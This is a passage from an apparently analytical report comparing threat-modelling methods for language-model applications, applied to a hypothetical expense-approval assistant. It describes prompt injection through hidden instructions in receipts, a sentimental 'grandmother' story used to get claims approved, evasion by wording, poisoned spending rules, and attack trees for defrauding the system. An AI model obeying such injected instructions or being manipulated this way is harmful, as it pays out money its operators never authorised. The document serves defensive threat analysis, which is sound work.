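The white paper rates PHANTOM-B against six alternatives: ATLAS, MAESTRO, the OWASP Top 10, OWASP's longer AI Exchange, a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF).

| Instrument | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Users of language models | Low | Low | High | Low |
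| ATLAS | Users of language models | High | High | Medium | High |
| BIML | Trainers of language models | High | High | High | High |
| AI Exchange | Data scientists | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| OWASP Top 10 | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| SAIF | Engineers who work on language models | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

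Shostack is rating his own tool, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratings. PHANTOM-B is the only instrument he rates low on both kinds of effort. To his credit, he also gives it the lowest rating for detail.

The uniqueness column is the hardest to accept. He marks ATLAS down because its entries overlap with another catalogue, ATT&CK, and the OWASP Top 10 because two of its items both fall under STRIDE's information disclosure. He rates PHANTOM-B "high", although the OWASP list also includes prompt injection and poisoning, and its misinformation item closely resembles hallucination in PHANTOM-B. PHANTOM-B's own prompts overlap too, since bias is often a training issue. The rating makes more sense if he means that PHANTOM-B overlaps little with STRIDE, which was one of his aims.

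Shostack rates the effort to learn MAESTRO as "very high" because MAESTRO doesn't follow the Four Question Framework, which he invented. That is a real difficulty for a team already trained in his approach, but other teams wouldn't necessarily find it so hard. He also rates the effort of using MAESTRO but leaves three other columns unevaluated.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition August 3, 2026, and credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, describes each item and traces it through earlier editions.

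| 2026 | 2025 | Item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through answers, logs or calls to tools |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on is not what it claims to be |
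| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the model or the data it learns from or looks up |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests exhaust the system's capacity or run up its costs |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a credible wrong answer |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders learn the instructions and other hidden text given to the model |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that selects text for the model leaks data or returns the wrong text |
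| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order in earlier editions. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of these records had enough detail for classifiers to sort them. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one unusual year of data cannot overturn practitioners' judgement.

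Prompt injection is one of the two items on which the vote and the incident data differed most usefully. Voters put it first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection so hard that fewer clean attacks reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

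They may be right, but a low count alone can't show that. Public databases would also miss successful attacks that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet, such as one that made an expense assistant wrongly pay a hotel bill. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that defence explains the low count.

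Misinformation had the opposite result. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it ended up seventh. Invicti thinks this is probably still too low, because a wrong answer can now trigger an action in another program. That is a fair concern for the expense assistant, where a wrong recommendation becomes a payment. But the incident data may also be biased, since outsiders can notice and report a wrong answer more easily than a hidden instruction.

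### Three items applied to the expense assistant

**Excessive agency** has three causes, according to Respan's summary: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The expense assistant could have all three. The payment service might let the agent program change employees' bank details, which it never needs to do. The program's credentials might allow payments of any size. The program also pays approved claims without human confirmation.

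The company can fix these problems without knowing how an attacker would fool the model. It can remove the unused function, cap the payments, and require a person to confirm large claims. The 2026 edition's general advice is also to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the system so that nothing important breaks. Larry Maccherone, the founder of a software company, objected in comments to ReversingLabs that reducing an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That might matter for software that maintains itself, but it is a weak argument for letting an expense program change bank details.

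**Unbounded consumption** resembles STRIDE's denial of service, which already led the team to consider thousands of long receipts being uploaded at the end of the quarter. The 2026 edition concentrates on the cost of requests that take little effort to send but are expensive to answer. A claimant could upload one short receipt containing a puzzle that keeps the model reasoning for a long time, or an error that makes the agent program keep retrying the same call. A limit on uploads would not stop either, so the company also needs a limit on spending.

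**Improper output handling** concerns what happens after the model has answered. Suppose the assistant shows the model's reasons to whoever reviews flagged claims. A claimant could put web code in a receipt, and the model might copy it into its reasons. The reviewer's browser could then run the code while the reviewer is logged in and able to approve claims. In PHANTOM-B, this threat would fall only under "missing security engineering", a prompt that helps only if someone in the room already knows about this kind of attack.

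### The separate list for agents

OWASP has a second list for systems in which the model acts through tools, keeps a memory or deals with other agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* gives the list's publication date as December 9, 2025, and says more than 100 experts developed it. Fidelis Security describes the list as the quick version of a longer OWASP taxonomy with 17 types of threat.

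Its ten items, under the names used in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* among others, are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
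8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Several of these items can be steps in a single attack. Straiker, which sells security for agents, describes a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. In the expense assistant, a receipt with hidden instructions could hijack the goal, the agent program could misuse the payment service, and an accountant could accept the payment because the assistant had approved it. A team that treats each item separately might record three threats without seeing how they connect.

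OWASP intends the first list for models used as components and the second for models that take actions. The expense assistant falls between the two because its model only makes a recommendation, but the program around it acts on that recommendation immediately. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases. The company would then have to consider 20 items, some of which clearly don't apply. For example, the assistant has no other agents to communicate with.

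### How the AI Exchange narrows the threats

The AI Exchange is a separate OWASP project with more than 300 pages of guidance on all kinds of AI, and it has a decision tree for discarding threats that don't apply. Strictly, the tree narrows the Exchange's own catalogue and not the Top 10 lists, but the two overlap heavily. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* sets out the questions. These are the main ones, with answers for the expense assistant:

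| Question | Answer | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a generative model? | Yes | Considers direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Who trains the model? | The provider | Checks the provider, and sets aside poisoning during its own development, theft of the model and leaks of training data |
| Who runs the model? | The provider | Relies on the provider to protect the running model |
| Does the system add data to the model's input? | Yes, the spending rules | Considers tampering with the rules |
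| Does the model classify things? | Yes, as in order or not | Considers evasion |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, payments | Rates the other threats as more serious |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes, some receipts are | Considers leaks of the input |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Considers harmful code in the output |

The Exchange also tells every team to consider attacks that exhaust the system's resources.

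The team then considers the impact, because a threat that applies in theory may do little harm in practice. The Exchange gives the example of an agent open to indirect prompt injection in a company that is only worried about data leaks. If the agent has no way to send data to an attacker, the company doesn't have to treat the risk. That exemption doesn't apply to the expense assistant, because an injection can make it pay out money even if no data leaves the company.

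The question about classification adds evasion attacks, which neither PHANTOM-B nor either Top 10 names. In an evasion attack, someone misleads a model with data instead of instructions, as spammers do when they add harmless words to an email. An employee might notice that the assistant approves anything described as a "client dinner" and start using those words for dinners with friends. A filter that looks for instructions in receipts would not catch this.

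However, the tree leaves out hallucination and bias, because the Exchange covers only manipulation by attackers. The tree would not lead the company to the invented spending rule or to the delays for employees with foreign receipts. The tree also depends on honest answers. Indirect prompt injection applies when a system inserts untrusted data into a prompt, so a company that considers its employees trustworthy could wrongly discard the threat.

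### Mnemonics, ranked lists and box-ticking

A mnemonic such as PHANTOM-B has to be short enough to remember, and Shostack's company prints it on a wallet card. A ranked list such as OWASP's can be much more specific. In its 2026 edition, the item on improper output handling covers programs that automatically load an outside image linked in a model's answer, which can send data to an attacker. Few teams would think of that risk from a single word such as "tampering".

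The cut-off at ten limits what a list can include. OWASP put new attacks into existing items, so prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images and audio. According to Respan, OWASP did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. But this makes the items broader and less like specific threats. The ranking also describes language model applications in general. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, for example, but they don't apply if the expense assistant gives the model its full spending rules each time.

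Items on a list can also overlap. Shostack criticised the overlap between sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, which the 2025 edition listed separately. OWASP has since renamed the second "hidden context exposure" and broadened it to include any hidden text given to the model, but has not merged the two. If a claimant gets the assistant to reveal that it never flags taxi fares below €30, the leak fits both items. The overlap does little harm in a brainstorm, but it can distort a report that counts how many of the ten risks a company has dealt with.

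CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says security teams use the OWASP lists to document AI risk for auditors and boards. According to Respan, auditors and large customers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, although they have no legal force. This encourages box-ticking. A company that sells an expense assistant may install a filter, write "yes" beside prompt injection on a customer's questionnaire, and never find out whether a user can get a claim paid by telling the assistant a sentimental story about a grandmother.

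Respan suggests that teams name the feature that makes each threat on the list possible and, if there is no such feature, check whether they have overlooked part of the system. It also suggests that they report anything they could not test as untested instead of counting it as a pass, and record which edition of the list they used, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

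PHANTOM-B can also become a box-ticking exercise, in which a team in a hurry writes one obvious threat beside each letter and stops. "Missing security engineering" is especially prone to this, because it is so broad that the easiest answer is "we did that".

Shostack's company also criticises catalogues more broadly, including the OWASP Top 10. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy writes that they take too much training, repeat what ordinary security work already covers, and produce findings that nobody can act on. The complaint about training doesn't fit the Top 10 well, since it is listed as easy to learn in Shostack's own table. The complaint about findings also applies to parts of PHANTOM-B, because a company that calls a hosted model can do little about poisoned training data except choose another provider.

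The best argument for short lists of either kind is that people learn them quickly and use them. A team that spends an hour on eight prompts or ten items will find more problems than one that leaves a 300-page guide unread. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, clients asked for something faster to teach, and Shostack says a team can apply PHANTOM-B in under an hour. He also says he validated it with large cloud companies and banks, but the white paper contains no validation results.

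OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of its list in the first 48 hours, which shows demand but not how people used it. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* recommends the list as a checklist for design reviews and a basis for training developers, though SecureFlag sells software that uses it. The comparison in *Emerging Challenges* is more useful evidence, because the methods that covered attacks on AI more explicitly were the ones that found prompt injection. That supports naming prompt injection explicitly for a team, as PHANTOM-B and the OWASP list both do.

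## PASTA, a seven-stage method from business goals to attack simulation

PHANTOM-B and the OWASP lists help a team think of threats, but the team still has to decide which ones are worth spending money on. The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA) is mainly a way to make that decision. Tony UcedaVélez, who runs the security consultancy VerSprite, created it with Marco Morana. UcedaVélez (2012) presented all seven stages at an OWASP conference in *Real World Threat Modeling Using the PASTA Methodology*, and he and Morana published a book about the method in 2015.

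PASTA is described as "risk-centric". According to VerSprite's *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling*, most security programmes can find flaws, but fewer can explain why one flaw matters more than twenty others. A team using PASTA therefore estimates what a threat would cost the business, tests whether the attack works, and spends its budget accordingly. UcedaVélez (2017), in *Risk Centric Application Threat Modeling Case Studies*, questions why anyone would spend time or money on security when there is little or no impact.

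VerSprite's *PASTA Threat Modeling* (2015), a one-day course, recommends PASTA's risk-centred approach to service providers and to businesses that already talk about "acceptable risk". It suggests an attacker-centred approach for nuclear facilities and a software-centred one for companies that only make software. The risk-centred approach probably suits the company with the expense assistant, since most employers tolerate a few inflated taxi fares.

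### The seven stages

The table draws mainly on UcedaVélez's 2017 talk. The times are his estimates for a first threat model.

| Stage | Starts from | What the team does | Produces | Main participants | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Business goals and legal duties | Works out what the system is for and what a compromise would cost | Risk profile and impact analysis | Managers, business analysts, compliance staff | 2–4 hours |
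| 2. Technical scope | Inventories and network designs | Lists the software, services and suppliers involved | List of everything an attacker could target | Software engineers | 3–4 hours |
| 3. Decomposition | That list and existing diagrams | Maps users, uses and data flows | Data flow diagram with trust boundaries | Software engineers | 8 hours |
| 4. Threat analysis | The diagram, logs and reports of attacks elsewhere | Works out who would attack, why and how | List of the most plausible threats | Business analysts, engineers, testers | 6 hours |
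| 5. Vulnerability analysis | The threats and the list from stage two | Scans for flaws and reviews the design | Weaknesses matched to threats | Vulnerability assessors, penetration testers, engineers | 12 hours |
| 6. Attack modelling | Threats and weaknesses | Draws attack trees and tries out the attacks | Report of what worked and why | Penetration testers, engineers, testers | 10 hours |
| 7. Residual risk | Impact analysis and attack results | Calculates the remaining risk and chooses defences | Risk report and list of defences | Engineers and penetration testers | 5 days |

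Architects share responsibility for every stage. The five days for the last stage include developing the defences.

### What the company could lose

At stage one, the team records the company's goal for the expense assistant, which is to pay honest claims within a day. It then estimates the cost of fraudulent approvals. VerSprite's course rates fraud losses as easy to quantify, lawsuits as moderately difficult and bad press as difficult.

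UcedaVélez calculates impact as the number of incidents multiplied by the loss from each. The loss from one incident is the value at stake multiplied by an "exposure factor", the share of that value the company would lose. All the expense assistant's figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose employees could file 200 bogus claims a year, averaging €800 each, and the company usually recovers a quarter of the money:

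- Loss per claim: €800 × 0.75 = €600
- Impact: 200 × €600 = €120,000 a year

This is the loss if every claim succeeds. The later stages estimate how many would.

Stage one can also reveal losses that don't look like security problems. VerSprite's course gives the example of a fast-food chain that wants quick service. Malware that slows the tills would harm that goal even if it stole nothing. Similarly, an attack that sends every expense claim to human review would defeat the assistant's purpose.

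At stage two, the team lists the assistant's parts, including the version of the language model and the company that hosts it. At stage three, the team can reuse its data flow diagram, but it must also list everyone who uses the system, including the person who edits the spending rules, whom the diagram leaves out. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* warns that out-of-date architecture documents limit the quality of this stage, however carefully the team does the rest.

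### Stage four needs a source of threats

In stage four, according to VerSprite's course, the team gathers reports of attacks elsewhere, reviews its own logs, collects audit reports of access violations, and identifies likely motives, attack routes and misuses. The course compares this to offender profiling. For the expense assistant, the team might picture an employee who is about to leave, has debts and has noticed which claims get approved.

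PASTA doesn't prescribe how to identify threats, so the team has to supply its own technique. Tan and Garg (2022), in *An Analysis of Open-source Automated Threat Modeling Tools*, point out that PASTA provides stages to follow rather than categories of threat like STRIDE's. The first three activities collect evidence of past or current attacks, and threat elicitation happens in the fourth.

Users fill this gap in different ways. UcedaVélez's 2017 slides list examples under five of STRIDE's six categories, leaving out information disclosure and adding extortion. *Threat Modeling*, a page in the software company GitLab's staff handbook, bases its process on PASTA and suggests STRIDE for defining the threats. VerSprite calls ATT&CK the dominant outside source at this stage. It cites a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security company McAfee, in which 54% of the organisations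 that had adopted ATT&CK used it for threat modelling. VerSprite acknowledges that this figure covers threat modelling in general, not PASTA specifically.

*PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's textbook, notes that stage four emphasises attacks that have already happened somewhere. This emphasis keeps the team realistic, but it can miss threats that arise from a system's unusual design, which matters a great deal for an AI system. The old expense portal's logs might show guessed passwords and duplicate receipts, but they wouldn't show instructions hidden in a receipt, because hiding them would have been pointless when a clerk read the claims.

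A team that relied on those logs and STRIDE could therefore finish stage four without listing prompt injection as a threat. The team would probably miss it in the later stages too, since it directs its scans and simulated attacks at the threats from stage four. Adding PHANTOM-B, an OWASP list or ATLAS at stage four would fill the gap.

### Weaknesses and the attack tree

At stage five, the team looks for weaknesses that would let the threats succeed. VerSprite advises against ranking them by severity score alone, because attackers are known to have exploited fewer than 5% of published vulnerabilities. In the expense assistant, a scanner might find an outdated library in the web front end, and a design review should find the password-only login and the agent program's unlimited power to pay. Neither would show how readily the model follows instructions in a receipt. Testers have to try this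 on the model itself, so stages five and six partly merge.

Stage six uses attack trees, a technique that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches are ways to achieve it. Where steps are joined by "or", the attacker needs only one of them. Where they are joined by "and", the attacker needs them all. The team draws a separate tree for each goal. This is one for the expense assistant, with an illustrative chance of success beside each step:

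- Goal: get the company to pay a bogus claim (any one route is enough)
  - Claim as a colleague (both steps needed): 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02
    - Steal the colleague's password: 0.10
    - Redirect the payment to another bank account: 0.20
  - Claim in one's own name and fool the model (both steps needed): 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30
    - Get the model to recommend approval (either way is enough): 0.30
      - Hide instructions in the receipt: 0.30
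      - Tell a story about a grandmother: 0.12
    - Get past any check before payment: 1.00, because there is none
  - Change the spending rules (both steps needed): 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
    - Gain access to the policy documents: 0.05
    - Get the model to apply the false rule: 0.90

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the steps before it have succeeded, so the team can multiply them. Where the attacker has a choice, the team uses the highest figure, assuming the attacker knows which way works best. Fooling the model is by far the attacker's best route. The team can also use the tree to choose where to defend, since a check before payment would obstruct both ways of fooling the model.

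UcedaVélez's 2012 talk has a longer tree for fraud against an online bank. The fraudster infects a customer's computer through a phishing email or a malicious advertisement, steals the login details, and transfers money to an accomplice who passes it on. The bank can interrupt the transfer even though it can't stop its customers from opening phishing emails.

Shevchenko and colleagues point out that attack trees are useful only to people who already understand the system and its security well, and that they come with no guidelines for assessing the steps. PASTA partly makes up for this by having testers carry out the attacks. For example, the 0.30 could come from a test in which the assistant approved 30 of 100 claims containing hidden instructions. The 0.05 for access to the policy documents might still be a guess.

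### Calculating the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company puts its defences in place. UcedaVélez calculates it as *R = (t × v ÷ c) × i*, where *t* is the probability of the threat, *v* is the probability that the vulnerability lets it succeed, *c* is the strength of the countermeasures and *i* is the impact.

The formula has no scale for *c*, and a team that entered 0 for "no countermeasures" would be dividing by zero. A workable choice is to let 1 mean no new defences and 4 mean defences that cut successful attacks to a quarter. Suppose there is an even chance that employees discover the hidden-instruction trick this year:

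- Without new defences: 0.5 × 0.30 ÷ 1 × €120,000 = €18,000
- With a person reviewing every claim above €300, who catches three-quarters of the bogus ones: 0.5 × 0.30 ÷ 4 × €120,000 = €4,500

If 2,000 claims a year exceed €300 and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 100 hours. At €40 an hour, the company would spend €4,000 to avoid an expected loss of €13,500. An injection filter that cost €20,000 a year would not be worth buying for this threat even if it worked perfectly.

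The result looks more precise than it is. If the chance that employees discover the trick is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the review saves only €2,700, which is less than it costs. The team can measure *v* by testing, but it has to estimate *t* from experience, and no company has much experience of employees injecting prompts into expense claims. The value of *c* may not last either, because an employee who learns about the €300 limit can file several claims for €290.

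### Success rates and model updates

A language model may approve a receipt with hidden instructions in one test and flag the same receipt in the next, so a single test shows very little. PASTA can accommodate this variation better than a method that only records whether a threat has been mitigated. UcedaVélez allows beginners to answer yes or no, but in more advanced versions penetration testers place an attack's chance of success in one of four bands: below 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and above 75%.

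Those bands are too coarse for an attack that is easy to repeat. Suppose an injected receipt works only 5% of the time, which puts it in the lowest band. An employee who files 20 such claims has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the flagged ones. The team should record the success rate per attempt and how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

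It should also record the number of trials, because 30 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 40%. That uncertainty alone would put the €18,000 between about €13,000 and €24,000.

GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* tells engineers to revisit a threat model when a feature changes or when people use it in a different environment. The provider of a hosted model can make such a change by updating the model, and the company might not notice. The list from stage two is then out of date, and the attack results from stage six no longer apply. If the new model can also follow web links, the team has to redraw the diagram and look for new threats. Most of the impact analysis from stage one still applies, because a fake hotel bill costs the company the same whichever model approves it.

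UcedaVélez estimates that repeating stages two, five and six takes 12 to 14 hours, and stage seven another five days. Few teams would do that for every update. It is quicker to keep the hostile receipts from stage six and rerun them whenever the model changes. If the attack success rate rises sharply, the team can reopen the analysis.

The worked examples from UcedaVélez and VerSprite don't test any of this, because they cover an online bank, the fast-food chain and CloudPets, an internet-connected soft toy. Criminals had copied children's voice recordings from a CloudPets database that was open to the internet and tried to extort money. UcedaVélez applied PASTA's stages to the toy after the breach, so his example can show that the method organises such a case well, but not that it would have found the open database in advance.

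GitLab's guide, which adapts PASTA for the company's engineers, comes closer to AI. GitLab asks them to consider whether customers could divert their language-model allowance to other purposes, but doesn't report what its teams found. The company also has an AI agent that drafts threat models using PASTA, but that is a use of AI for threat modelling, whatever system the agent analyses.

### Is the depth worth the time?

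The usual complaint about PASTA is that it is slow and bureaucratic. UcedaVélez estimates 41 to 44 hours for the first six stages, plus the five days, and assigns tasks to 15 roles. Tan and Garg estimate that a thorough threat model takes between a few hours and a full working day. Shevchenko and colleagues call PASTA "laborious and extensive". The many meetings and documents make it easy for a team to produce a good report without fixing much.

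*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* describes teams that ran out of time and patience with highly structured approaches before they had identified any real threats. It mentions PASTA as an example of a structured approach. VerSprite concedes that a small team with many applications is unlikely to do everything for each one, and that PASTA's documentation doesn't specify a minimum version.

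The best defence of PASTA's length is that shorter methods leave out the cost of an attack. VerSprite's *PASTA Threat Modeling for Security Architecture* argues that checklists show which controls are missing, but not what an attacker would do, what a successful attack would cost or which findings to fund this quarter. VerSprite sells this kind of work, but the point is sound. A manager can compare an €18,000 loss with €4,000 for a reviewer's time, but can't make that comparison when the threat is described only as "elevation of privilege".

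A team could also connect threats to their cost without a method like PASTA, for example by finding a threat with PHANTOM-B and then estimating its cost separately. VerSprite itself recommends using a separate risk model for stage seven, such as Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which expresses risk as probable financial loss. PASTA's advantage is that it requires the estimate, so a busy team is less likely to skip it. VerSprite has no data on whether the full method produces better outcomes than a lighter one.

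GitLab chose PASTA partly because it is risk-centric, but had to "strip it down" to fit its existing processes (GitLab, 2021). Its handbook says teams usually don't need all seven stages and in many cases need only the fourth, fifth and sixth, the stages for finding and testing threats. GitLab therefore often leaves out the first and last stages, although the link to business loss depends on them. UcedaVélez's own version for beginners instead consists of the first two stages plus standard good practice, so it includes no threat analysis.

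A team can also compare the cost of PASTA itself with the expected loss. The full process takes up to 84 working hours, counting the five days as 40 hours. If three people at €80 an hour took part throughout, it would cost about €20,000, more than the expense assistant's expected loss of €18,000 a year from bogus claims. The same effort would be easy to justify for a system that approves mortgages. Stage one takes only two to four hours, so a team can do it first and use the loss figure to decide how many of the other stages to pay for.

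## MAESTRO and asset-centred analysis, methods built for AI systems

With PASTA, a team must find its own source of threats, which is difficult if nobody on the team knows much about attacks on AI. Huang (2025) gave this as one reason for proposing MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. He also argued that older methods don't adequately cover agents that act unpredictably or interact with other agents. Ken Huang runs an AI training and consulting company and co-chairs AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that published the method. Bandara and colleagues responded to a similar complaint by adding one category to STRIDE, whereas Huang divided the whole system into seven layers and listed threats for each.

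### The seven layers

| Layer | What it contains | In the expense assistant | A threat from Huang's list, applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model at the agent's core | Hosted language model | A hidden trigger makes the model approve a claim |
| 2. Data operations | The agent's data and the systems that store and prepare it | Policy documents | Someone changes a spending rule |
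| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Agent program | A software library in the program contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Servers for the front end and agent program | An attacker moves from one server to another |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Audit log | The log exposes details of medical claims |
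| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer | Login and any payment limits | None clearly applies |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The users and applications that the agent deals with | Claimants, web front end and payment service | A claimant manipulates the agent program into misusing the payment service |

Huang's lists contain about 50 threats. He prescribes six steps for using them:

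1. Sort the system's components into the layers, and define what the agents can do, what their goals are and how they interact.
2. Go through each layer's list and adapt the threats to the system.
3. Look for threats that cross layers.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan defences against the most serious threats.
6. Put the defences in place, watch for new threats and update the threat model.

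The publication explains each step in only one or two sentences. The fourth step refers to a risk matrix that the publication doesn't include, so the team has to use a scale from another source.

The lists also have gaps. All seven threats in layer 6 concern AI agents that do security work, such as detecting intruders. The expense assistant has no such agents, so this layer would not prompt the team to question the password-only login. In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, expects teams to end up using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, which would cover the login.

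More surprisingly, none of the seven lists names prompt injection, though several entries come close, including "agent goal manipulation" in layer 7 and "adversarial examples" in layer 1. Huang names it later, where he gives an example threat for each of several common agent designs, but he puts it under conversational agents that accept almost any input. The expense assistant better fits his "task-oriented" design, and his example there is an attacker who floods the agent with requests. A team could therefore follow the publication closely and still not think of the grandmother story.

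The lists may have improved since then. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June 2026, has ten layers instead of seven. A companion paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups the layers into three domains: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; agency, environment and execution; and governance and accountability. The published applications described below predate this version or use the original seven layers.

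### From a false spending rule to a wrong payment

Huang's example of a cross-layer threat begins with a weakness in the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4). The attacker uses it to put malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), and that data corrupts the model (layer 1) at its next update. The company with the expense assistant doesn't train its model, but a poisoned policy document could do harm without any training:

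1. **Layer 4.** A dishonest employee breaks into the server that holds the policy documents.
2. **Layer 2.** He adds a rule that hotel bills marked "conference rate" need no further checks, whatever the amount.
3. **Layer 3.** The agent program copies the spending rules, including the false one, into its request to the model.
4. **Layer 1.** He files a hotel bill for €3,000 marked "conference rate", and the model recommends approval.
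5. **Layer 7.** The agent program orders the payment service to pay him.
6. **Layer 5.** The audit log records a claim that the assistant approved under the company's rules.

The model works correctly throughout, so a more careful model would not help. The company could interrupt the chain in several other places. The agent program could reject any policy document that differs from the last approved version, and the payment service could cap the amount. If the log recorded which version of the rules applied to each claim, an auditor could find the false rule later.

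The attack tree from PASTA's sixth stage already had a branch for changing the spending rules. The tree is better for comparing an attacker's options, while working through the layers makes the team look at parts the attacker doesn't need to touch, such as the log. Huang's only technique for finding such chains is to analyse how the layers interact. Seven layers make 21 pairs, and this chain involves six layers.

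OWASP has analysed a similar system, an expense reimbursement agent that searches a database for the relevant policy passages and has human reviewers. The analysis is in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies OWASP's own list of agent threats to systems of several agents, and is summarised in *Case Studies*, from a reference website based on the guide. In the most dangerous chain in the summary, which needs no attacker, the model invents a rule, the search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim.

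Other weaknesses are easier to exploit. The agent may flag a receipt on the first attempt and approve it on the second, so someone could get a flagged receipt approved by resubmitting it. It may also apply old rules because nobody has updated the searchable copy of the policy. *Case Studies* describes these as plausible scenarios, not incidents. Many of them come from an extended catalogue of threats that OWASP's guide added to MAESTRO, so they are partly evidence for the usefulness of that longer list, not only of MAESTRO's layers.

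### A method or a map of the system?

MAESTRO is a method in that it prescribes steps from a description of the system to a set of defences. The *Overview* on the same reference website calls it a "layered architectural methodology". The website's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* is much fuller than Huang's six steps. The team studies the business, the architecture, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of assets before it identifies threats in the sixth phase. A *Quickstart* for teams with only 30 minutes allots 15 minutes to describing the system, 10 to threats and 5 to defences.

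Many users stop after the description, or treat it as the main benefit, as Infosecurity Magazine does in its scheme for the four questions. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), a security analysis of agents that use the web, matches each component to a layer "before we start the threat model". Even Huang has described MAESTRO this way. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) calls it a "conceptual map" and presents a tool that scans code and sorts its findings by layer. The tool uses the layers to label problems it has already found, much as somebody might fill in a STRIDE column afterwards.

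A third possibility is to regard MAESTRO as a long prompt list arranged by layer. The threat lists take up far more of Huang's publication than the steps do, which supports this view. By the definitions used here, MAESTRO is still a multi-stage method, but a loosely specified one, since its steps have no stated inputs or outputs. A team that borrows only the layers will produce an organised inventory but will not identify any threats.

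MAESTRO fits the four questions better than Shostack suggests. Huang's first step covers what the team is working on, the second and third cover what can go wrong, and the fifth covers what to do about it. In the sixth step, the team monitors the system and looks for new threats, but MAESTRO omits the last question, whether the team's analysis was any good.

### MAESTRO applied to real agent systems

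Huang, who invented MAESTRO, was among the first to apply it. In *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, Huang and Habler (2025) analysed a protocol that lets agents exchange messages. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) did the same for applications that use the protocol. Some developers have applied MAESTRO to their own systems. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent that monitors computer networks and used MAESTRO's seven layers to look for its weaknesses. *AAGATE* (2025) presents a platform for governing AI agents. The platform's designers began by sorting its parts into MAESTRO's layers.

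The most thorough application is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which analyses version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 lets a shopping agent buy things for a user, who authorises purchases through signed "mandates". The user can either approve each purchase or set limits and leave, in which case the agent later signs for a particular purchase with its own key.

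The signatures stop anyone from altering a mandate, but they don't protect the product descriptions and messages that the agent reads beforehand. An attacker can therefore manipulate the agent into preparing a bad purchase, which can then receive a valid signature. The expense assistant has the same weakness, because a secure connection to the payment service doesn't show that the claim deserved to be paid.

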